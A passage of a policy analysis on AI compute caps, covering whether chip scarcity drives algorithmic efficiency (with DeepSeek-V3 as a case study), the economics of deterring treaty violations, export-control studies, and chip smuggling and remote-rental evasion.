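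Other work suggests that scarce hardware would slow research. Sastry and colleagues note that compute is arguably a major driver of algorithmic progress, because it lets researchers try more designs and see effects that appear only at scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links AI progress to growth in compute and projects that some capabilities would arrive years later if that growth slowed, though the paper describes its experimental support as limited.

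Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models how well research labour can replace compute. In one version, adding unlimited research labour while compute stays fixed speeds up software progress by at most a factor of 32, which corresponds to giving labour and compute equal weight in the model's formula. With the same formula, cutting compute to a quarter roughly halves the speed of progress, and a developer would need almost seven times as much research labour to restore it. These results depend heavily on the assumed elasticity of substitution, here about 0.83. If that value is roughly right, moving some staff from scaling to efficiency would make up for only part of the lost compute.

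A limit could also redirect researchers towards different kinds of algorithm. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that mainly help at high levels of compute from those that improve efficiency at every scale. A capped developer has little use for methods that help only in very large training runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier. Strong caps might shift their work towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful for smaller models. These are also the innovations most useful to someone training a model below the cap or on a hidden cluster. A cap could therefore slow algorithmic progress overall while encouraging the innovations that most undermine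 the cap.

### A prize just out of reach

The smooth curves in the table don't cover a developer that wants one particular thing, such as a model that can find serious flaws in a rival's military software. Suppose such a model takes 50 units of effective compute. A developer with 100 units can already build it, so a better algorithm doesn't help with that goal. If a cap cuts the developer to 25 units, an algorithm that doubles efficiency makes the model possible again, so it is worth as much to the developer as the model itself.

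A cap encourages efficiency research only when developers are close to the capability it blocks. If the model takes 1,000 units, the developer needs a tenfold improvement without the cap and a fortyfold improvement with it. Most developers would find the fortyfold target less attractive. The argument that limits encourage breakthroughs is therefore strongest just after a cap takes away a capability that developers already had or were about to reach, and much weaker if governments impose the cap early, when the dangerous capability is still far off.

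The value of a secret algorithmic advance also depends on how quickly rivals improve. In open competition, rivals improving their methods threefold a year would overcome a secret tenfold advantage in about two years. If a treaty slowed everyone else to 1.5-fold a year, the same advantage would last nearly six years. A lone violator would therefore stay ahead for longer than any company could expect to today.

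But restraint by rivals also removes a reason to cheat. Barnett points out that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. A government that trusts its rivals to comply doesn't need a secret programme to protect itself, though it might still want one to get ahead.

A government that expects a model to cause a global catastrophe has no reason to want it. But Barnett expects people to disagree about how risky a given model is, and those who think the risk is small will be the most tempted. He thinks the temptation could be especially strong with models that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that can do harm directly.

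### When breaking the rules pays

Whether the temptation leads to a violation depends on the chance of getting caught. Let G be the gain from a successful violation, compared with obeying the rules, and L the loss if the authorities detect it. If the chance of detection is p, and a violator who is caught gains nothing, the expected result is (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive when

p < G/(G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 30, the violation has a positive expected value if the chance of detection is below 25%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

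| Assumption | Violation pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| G = 10, L = 30 | 25% |
| The gain is three times as large | 50% |
| The violator keeps the gain even if caught | 33% |
| Secrecy costs 4, whatever happens | 15% |
| The research has only a one-in-five chance of success | 6% |

The research risk makes the largest difference here. A covert project has to pay for its secrecy and risk punishment before anyone knows whether the breakthrough exists. Someone who has already found the algorithm, perhaps before the ban or by accident, would be much more tempted to break the ban. The chance of detection also grows with the length of the project. At 10% a year, it reaches 27% over three years, which is enough to deter the violator in the first row from a three-year project but not from a two-year one.

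Deterrence depends on how likely potential violators think they are to be detected. Barnett writes that states must believe both that others will detect violations and that consequences will follow. He mentions military force as a possible response in extreme cases but acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. If they are unwilling, L could be small for a powerful state. But he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others.

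For individuals, L could easily be large. The draft treaty requires each country to prohibit and prevent restricted research but leaves the penalties mostly open, and Scher thinks they could include prison. He also expects the research to become stigmatized and investors to withdraw because of the legal and financial risk. His speculative guess is that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The penalties would deter researchers much less if their own government had secretly ordered the work, since that government would have to prosecute them.

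Banning efficiency research removes most of its commercial value, even if nobody detects the work. If governments cap hardware but allow the research, a company can publish its discovery, patent it or sell a better model, as long as its training runs stay under the cap. The research becomes the main legal way to compete. Where the research is illegal, a company can't easily advertise a discovery or use it to raise money. It would also struggle to sell the resulting model to millions of customers, because serving them takes large data centres, which inspectors would be watching.

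A violator who needs only a few copies of the model loses much less. A government could run them on a small cluster in a secret facility and use them for espionage or weapons research without offering them to the public.

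## Efficiency research under chip export controls

The US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of whether scarce hardware leads to better algorithms. Since October 2022, Chinese laboratories have been unable to legally buy Nvidia's best chips, while American laboratories have bought as many as they could afford.

The controls created a partial shortage, at least at first. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to satisfy the 2022 rules and sold it in China until the US government restricted it in October 2023. The government restricted another permitted chip, the H20, in April 2025, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). The Chinese models that started the debate about efficiency date from 2024, when laboratories still had the H800s they had bought and could legally buy H20s.

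### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about two months, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*), eleven times as many as V3.

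Most of this elevenfold difference comes from one design choice. Llama is a "dense" model, which uses all of its 405 billion weights on every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek's own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama. If both models trained on similar amounts of text, that accounts for a factor of 9.8. Each H800-hour then did only about 13% more useful arithmetic than each H100-hour, even though DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit precision, which in theory is twice as fast as the usual 16-bit.

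The mixture-of-experts design is older than the export controls. DeepSeek's report compares its version with GShard, which was published in 2021. Mistral, a French company that the chip controls did not affect, had also released models of this type. DeepSeek improved the design, but Meta could have used the published idea too.

The timing also favours DeepSeek, because V3 came out five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If methods generally improve by 3× to 10× a year, five months of ordinary progress amounts to a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, which would overlap with the gain from the design.

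DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run and, as the technical report states, excludes earlier research and tests of individual components. One of those tests compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on a model similar to the earlier DeepSeek-V2, for about a trillion tokens. At 155 billion operations per token, a single such run takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the compute used in the final run. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of one of its own reasoning models, and the figure excludes that model's cost. Llama's figure also covers only the final run, so the omission may not distort the comparison much, but catching up cost DeepSeek more than $5.6 million.

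A fairer test compares V3's efficiency with the general trend. Training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the slowest of the published rates, matching GPT-4 would have taken about a seventh of the compute by then. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so it was ahead of that rate. At 6× a year, however, the expected saving would have been 23-fold, so V3's efficiency was within the range that ordinary progress would explain.

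### What the restricted chip changed

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. The data travel over Nvidia's NVLink connections within a server of eight H800s, and over a slower network called InfiniBand between servers. To comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. It also cut the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for training AI.

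DeepSeek's most direct response was to avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer's work among several chips. The chips then have to combine their results at every layer, which Zhao and colleagues found inefficient over the slower links. Without that technique, memory became a tighter constraint, so DeepSeek's engineers stored some values at lower precision and recalculated others when needed.

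The mixture of experts made communication between chips harder, because each token has to be sent to whichever chips hold its experts. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as computation, so chips that did one and then the other would spend half their time waiting. A scheduling method called DualPipe overlaps the two, so the chips work on one batch of data while another is in transit. Eliminating all of the waiting could at most double the speed of training.

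DeepSeek also limited how many servers each token could be sent to. V3 chooses eight experts for each token from 256 spread over eight servers. "Node-limited routing" restricts the choice to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand, the slower network between servers, once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. This cuts the maximum number of InfiniBand crossings per token from eight to four.

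The table separates methods that reduce the arithmetic needed for training from methods that get the arithmetic done faster or save memory.

| Method | Main saving | Fewer training FLOP? | A response to slower NVLink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About nine-tenths of the operations per token, compared with Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | No, it adds traffic |
| Latent attention, which compresses the model's record of earlier text | Memory when the model runs: 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B | No | No |
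| 8-bit training | Up to half the computing time, and half the memory for values stored this way | No | Partly, since it also halves some of the traffic |
| DualPipe | Up to half the total time | No | Partly |
| Node-limited routing | Up to half the traffic between servers | No | Partly |
| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside each server | No | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues present the last three as adaptations to the H800. But two of them mainly deal with traffic over InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed down, so a developer with H100s would probably want them too. The other, giving up tensor parallelism, makes sense only because of the restriction, and it recovers speed that DeepSeek would not have lost with better chips.

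Most of these methods do not weaken a cap written in FLOP. A developer who finishes a run of 10^24 operations in half the time has still performed 10^24 operations. Faster methods do weaken a limit on the number of chips, because the same small cluster can complete more training before anyone finds it. Of the methods in the table, only mixture of experts weakens both kinds of limit, and developers were already using it before the controls.

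Export controls may have encouraged DeepSeek to adopt a model that uses only a small part of itself at a time. The company's network design could have connected up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000, according to Zhao and colleagues. A company with that limit has an obvious reason to choose such a model. With eight times as many chips, DeepSeek might have used the same model design to train a larger one.

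### The dispute over the cause

In January 2025, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published an article arguing that chip export controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the article in discussing how Chinese companies responded.

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) make the related argument that better software can defeat controls based on hardware performance. They base it on Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The project's documentation says that Tencent trained the model on H20s. Tencent used a 16-bit number format that Google introduced in 2019, and spread the model over many chips with Microsoft's DeepSpeed software.

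The Tencent case is good evidence that a restricted laboratory can use published methods, but weak evidence that scarcity led anyone to invent new ones. The techniques Tencent used were all available to American laboratories, and Gupta and colleagues describe the case as an example of "broader gains in efficiency" in machine learning. They add that American academics, who can't get the best chips either, use similar tricks for that reason. It is also hard to judge efficiency from a good model trained on weaker chips without knowing how many chips were used and for how long. Tencent had better hardware for at least one project, since Gupta and colleagues found that it had used A100s, an older restricted chip, for an image model released the same year.

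The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, by contrast defends the controls and calls compute the "binding constraint" on China. It says Chinese technology founders have named export controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, as the main obstacle to their progress. It also claims that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on older Nvidia chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad, which conflicts with DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s.

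The founders' complaints are consistent with Brookings's argument, because a shortage can push engineers to get more out of every chip and still leave them with less effective compute than they would have had without it. The net effect matters for export controls, but the efficiency gain alone can undermine a treaty cap.

Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, expects the controls to slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. He worked on the research behind *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which found that the most valuable innovations tend to be scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with compute. His example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew. Labs short of compute may never notice such benefits.

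DeepSeek is an awkward case for this argument because Josephson says that V3's most important innovations were scale-dependent, yet DeepSeek got them to work under the controls. He accepts that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to identify promising methods. If so, controls that leave a laboratory with 2,000 chips won't prevent it from finding most promising methods, although they may reduce how many it can test at once.

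Josephson also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small efficiency gains of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and gave no data. But if he is right, American companies with plenty of chips were making gains as large as those that people credit to China's chip shortage. They used the savings to train better models, so their training runs did not get smaller.

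### Whether efficiency helps the compute-poor more

Efficiency research could still help Chinese laboratories catch up if they were better at it than their rivals. Shared improvements leave the gap unchanged, so only gains that favour laboratories with less compute can close it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether "compute-poor" laboratories, which have about a tenth of the compute of frontier laboratories, can make up the difference. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

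A laboratory short of chips can more easily try a risky new algorithm, because its training runs are small and it loses less if one fails. Frontier companies, whose runs are many times larger, may therefore prefer methods that they know will work.

However, AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, and richer companies can run more of them. Even poor laboratories such as MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Richer companies can also hire better researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models and the discovery of scaling laws, came from Google and OpenAI. According to the essay, compute-rich laboratories probably innovate faster than compute-poor ones.

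Copying does little to narrow the gap between rich and poor laboratories, because the rich ones read the poor ones' published work too. Distillation helps the poor ones more, and the author guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. He acknowledges that his evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would let a compute-poor laboratory overtake the leaders.

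Changes in the gap over time would be a more direct test. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the gaps between the two countries in total compute and in capability have not changed much. If the controls had made Chinese laboratories improve their methods faster than American ones, the capability gap should have narrowed. But the gap in compute used for individual training runs has grown somewhat. If that is the better measure, Chinese laboratories must have gained some relative efficiency to keep the capability gap from widening. That gain could have come from distillation as easily as from their own discoveries.

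The Chinese models of 2026 have not settled how the controls affected efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, name Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as a recent example of a prominent Chinese model developed despite the chip restrictions. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Neither point answers the question, because a strong model is evidence of efficient methods only if it took less compute than comparable models, and a widening gap may simply reflect the huge data centres that American companies are building.

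### Studies of firms under export controls

No single laboratory can show what it would have done without the controls. Economists deal with this problem by comparing firms affected by a restriction with similar unaffected firms.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that restrictions increase innovation. It studies a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government proposed restricting 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. For the years 2001 to 2013, the paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

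Relative to the comparison group, the rule cut the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5% of their earlier average and their imports from the whole world by 55.4%. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Privately owned firms accounted for most of the response.

These firms' patent applications rose by 65.1% in technologies related to the restricted goods and by 41.6% in others, so they did more than try to replace what they had lost. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted goods, with no significant increase elsewhere. An AI laboratory is like the importers because it has lost an input and can change how it works, while Chinese chipmakers are like the suppliers. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains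 Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a similar response among chipmakers, with the controls adding urgency to China's push to make its own chips. If that push succeeds, Chinese laboratories will have less need for efficient algorithms.

The comparison may be biased because the US government chose which goods to drop partly by their military value, so the affected firms may have worked in fields that the Chinese government was already keen to support. Liu and colleagues allowed for differences in the firms' earlier growth, research and patenting, and checked their results with other methods of matching firms. Subsidies paid after the rule took effect are harder to rule out as a cause. They cite a study of Russian firms that did better after Western sanctions in 2014 because their government subsidised them. If something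 similar happened in China, the innovation came from the state's response as much as from scarcity. Patent counts also measure how many inventions firms claimed, and may not reflect how useful those inventions were.

In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for a different kind of restriction. They studied the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. They compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted firms, using patents filed from 2006 to 2021. After listing, firms produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less.

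The decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors, and it was smaller at firms with many patents of their own. Cao and colleagues also found a modest fall in patents among unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields, and a modest rise in fields that supply technology to the listed firms.

The two results are compatible if losing equipment encourages firms to invent but losing collaborators makes invention harder. Chip controls are closer to the 2007 rule, because Chinese researchers can still read American papers and use published methods. A treaty that banned research as well as capping hardware would also break up collaborations, so the Entity List may be a better guide to its effects. Neither study covers the October 2022 chip controls, and both count patents, which are a poor measure of algorithmic progress because companies often publish their algorithms or keep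 them secret instead of patenting them.

Other patent evidence is mixed. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares fields affected by US restrictions with unaffected fields. In the affected fields, American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China, while Chinese applicants' filings at home did not fall significantly. But Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because losing American customers had reduced their reward for innovation.

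*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. That study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, covers semiconductor companies from the United States and allied countries, so it measures the effect of controls on innovation in the countries that impose them, not in China. It uses the companies' statements to investors to separate those affected by the controls from those that reported no impact. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies raised their research spending by 68%, compared with 27% for the rest. The affected companies were also the ones selling into the AI boom, which is CSIS's leading explanation for the difference.

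Jin and colleagues come closest to measuring algorithmic research. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on efficient computing, including compressing models, running them more efficiently, and adapting them by training only a small share of their weights. They also tracked how often developers made their own copies of openly shared language-model code. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

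These are associations, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and interest in running and adapting language models rose around the world. China may have responded more strongly for reasons unrelated to chips, including a government policy of promoting open-source software that began years earlier. The research areas also don't closely match the concern about compute caps, because compressing a finished model or running it more efficiently helps people use it on weaker hardware but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a more capable one.

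### Public methods and hidden hardware

Everything known about these efficiency gains comes from laboratories that chose to disclose them. DeepSeek published V3's design, described its training methods in detail, and released the model's weights and some of the code. Tencent released weights and training code for Hunyuan-Large. American companies could therefore study and reuse methods that Chinese engineers had developed under the controls.

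The controls may even have encouraged this openness. Jin and colleagues suggest that uncertain access to foreign technology makes open models more valuable to China, because Chinese developers can run and improve them without depending on an American company. But secrecy about hardware seems to have increased. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have given Chinese owners more reason to hide their supercomputers, particularly any with smuggled chips.

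This evidence can't show how common secret discoveries are, because it would not include a laboratory that found an efficient method and told nobody. It also comes from a setting where efficiency research is legal and publishing it wins users and prestige. Neither would be true under a treaty that banned the research.

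## Smuggling and other evasion of hardware controls

A developer that cannot buy enough chips can look for better algorithms or for other ways to get chips. Since the US export controls began, buyers have smuggled chips into China, rented them in other countries, and bought them while sales were still legal. Some developers have also allegedly copied the abilities of models that rivals trained on better hardware. These methods weaken the controls without any advance in efficiency.

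Evasion of hardware controls affects the case against compute limits in two opposing ways. A developer with another source of hardware has less need for a better algorithm. But a developer that finds one anyway can do much more with it on chips that no authority knows about.

### The prosecutions

The table lists the main US cases since late 2025. Guilty pleas support some of the figures, but most are still allegations.

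| Case | Chips | Value | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida case, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two later shipments stopped | About $3.9 million | Charges against four people |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | Guilty pleas by one man and his company, charges against two other men |
| Super Micro case, March 2026 | Servers with restricted chips, including B200s, H100s and H200s | About $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges and one is at large |
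| Thailand case, March 2026 | 750 servers ordered, 600 with restricted chips | About $170 million, attempted | Charges against three people |
| Earthmade case, October 2026 | Servers, including some with H100s | More than $300 million | Plea of not guilty |

Some of the firmest evidence of smuggling comes from Operation Gatekeeper, because Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, admitted their part in the scheme in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others falsified shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025, and the scheme received more than $50 million from China. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Prosecutors accuse two other men of conspiring with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, but those charges are unproven.

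In the Super Micro case, The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Headlines often merge the two figures. The indictment does not name Super Micro Computer, the Californian manufacturer widely believed to have made the servers, as a defendant.

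The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Prosecutors say he helped stage dummy servers for a government inspection after the real ones had gone to China. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

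The Thailand case may not have involved any smuggled chips. The Daily Signal reports that three people allegedly began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies, and that the purchases seem to have failed by February 2024. Nvidia and Supermicro had alerted the authorities. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says the would-be smugglers never got any chips from it. Police arrested one of the three in March 2026 and the other two surrendered three days later, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

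In the Earthmade case, too, the alleged shipments took place well before the arrest. On 1 October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced a three-count indictment of Greg Lui, the Californian businessman who owns Earthmade Computer. An FBI official said in the announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Lui has pleaded not guilty.

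The Florida case is much smaller, with a total value of about $3.89 million according to Tom's Hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice charged two American and two Chinese citizens, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips. The Edge Singapore reports that two shipments were allegedly completed between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement disrupted two more.

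Taiwan has also brought a case. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

### How much hardware gets through

We can use a purchase described in the Earthmade indictment to estimate how many chips these sums would buy. Lui's company allegedly bought 100 H100 servers for more than $22 million, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so each chip cost about $27,500. At that price, the $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper would buy about 5,800 H100s, nearly three times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

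The Florida, Gatekeeper and Earthmade cases and the $510 million in the Super Micro case total about 35,000 H100s by the same conversion. The total would be about 108,000 if all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China. These figures are rough because newer chips are more expensive and more powerful, and the Gatekeeper value includes attempted exports.

The best-known estimate of the whole trade comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2025, it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggling could have been a minor or a major source of China's supply.

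Court cases cannot narrow the range of smuggling estimates much, because they don't show what share of smuggling the authorities catch. If 35,000 chips appear in known cases, the total is 70,000 if the authorities catch half of all smuggling and 350,000 if they catch a tenth. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling, or better enforcement against the same amount.

Prosecutions also come years after the alleged conduct. The Thailand plan collapsed two years before the arrests, and the alleged Earthmade shipments began three years before the indictment. A government relying on prosecutions in 2024 would have known about few of the chips being smuggled at the time.

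The authorities' priorities also affect the count. US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024 over concerns that it had helped Chinese buyers, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Megaspeed was among the department's first additions to the list in more than a year, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department cited a risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

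Nvidia's sales by country are not much better as a guide to who controls its chips or where they are. The company used to sort its revenue by the customer's billing address. In November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings attributed to companies based in China, CBS News reports. Those sales may all have been legal.

Nvidia has argued that smuggling can't achieve much. A company spokesman told Maruccia (2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*) that data centres are massive, complex systems and that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Both would make a very large smuggled cluster harder to run. The argument is less persuasive for a few hundred or a few thousand chips, especially if they come in complete servers, and Nvidia has a commercial interest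 in making it.

The controls on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 show that a technology embargo can leak badly. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods critical to its weapons, including many kinds of chip, were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. Much of this trade went through third countries. Fortune (2026) reports that enforcement has since caught some of the diverted goods, but ordinary microcontrollers still reach Russia.

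AI chips should be easier to control than microcontrollers, which cost little and go into household goods worldwide. A weapon may need only a handful of microcontrollers, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive AI chips in working servers. The Russian case is therefore a better guide to whether a determined state can get some controlled hardware than to whether it can get enough for the largest training runs. Enforcers of a treaty cap, however, have to worry about much smaller quantities.

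Penalties for breaking the controls can be large. Fortune counts nearly $420 million in US penalties and forfeitures over twelve months in cases involving semiconductor technology for China. Applied Materials received the largest penalty, $252 million, for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment. Suppose a company expects to gain half the value of its shipments and to pay twice their value if caught. By the deterrence formula, breaking the controls is profitable on average if the chance of detection is below 20%. Smuggling continues, which suggests that at least some smugglers either expect to get away with it or earn more than this example assumes.

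### Renting chips abroad

For most of the period since 2022, Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing time in data centres abroad. The export controls did not generally prevent this, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. They restricted shipments to China and to companies headquartered there, but not remote use of chips that someone else owned.

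The quantities were probably large. A New York Times analysis of trade records, cited by CBS News, found that Aivres, a California company with a Chinese parent, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100. The hardware went to Megaspeed and another company, Aolani, which provided cloud services to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance. The $5.6 billion total is more than twice the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

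The US government closed part of this route in November 2026. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a rule that requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together.

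The same rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier must ask who a data centre's customers are, and if the data centre won't say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

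The threshold suits a regime meant to keep a rival behind. Based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, 760 chips would take about five months to repeat the training run, and today's frontier runs are far larger. But 760 H100s is almost fifty times the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave undeclared. That many chips would also support much research into algorithms, which may need only small experiments.

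Rented chips are easier to oversee than smuggled ones. The data centre has an address and an owner, who knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off their access. A government that learned of a suspicious project could act within hours. But the owner may not know what a customer is training, and may have little reason to ask until the law requires it.

### Stockpiles and legal sales

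It is legal to buy chips before a rule restricting them takes effect, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. The rule cannot easily recover hardware already inside the country.

Governments often give buyers time to react. Katten says the new rule on data centres allows a 90-day transition period for existing arrangements. An earlier US rule, announced in January 2025, would have required licences worldwide, but in May 2025 the government said it would not enforce the rule. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that the gap before that rule was replaced let data-centre capacity spread in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent it.

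Better algorithms make a stockpile of chips more useful over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same chips deliver nine times as much effective compute after two years. A stockpile that looks harmless when a compute cap takes effect could therefore become dangerous even if its owner acquires no more chips.

Negotiations over a treaty cap could take years, giving a government that expected a cap time to buy and hide chips. The draft treaty's 120-day period for registering clusters would begin only after the negotiations ended. Chips already smuggled into a country would be especially hard to find, since their owners have practice at hiding them and their sellers have reason to keep quiet.

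The United States has meanwhile relaxed its controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Justice Department made Operation Gatekeeper public the same day, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out. The H200, one of the chips Hsu admitted smuggling, computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

Nvidia still needs licences for these sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data reported by Head Topics. That is more than six times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, though the number delivered may be lower than the number approved.

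Legal sales should reduce the demand for smuggled H200s, and the US government also learns who the buyers are. The sales should not reduce the demand for smuggled Blackwell chips, which remain under strict controls, though some have reached China anyway, according to CBS News. Legal sales also make recent Chinese models even weaker evidence about the effects of chip scarcity. If most of the approved chips arrive, a Chinese laboratory that develops an efficient method in 2027 may have had access to far more hardware than DeepSeek had in 2024.

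### Copying a stronger model

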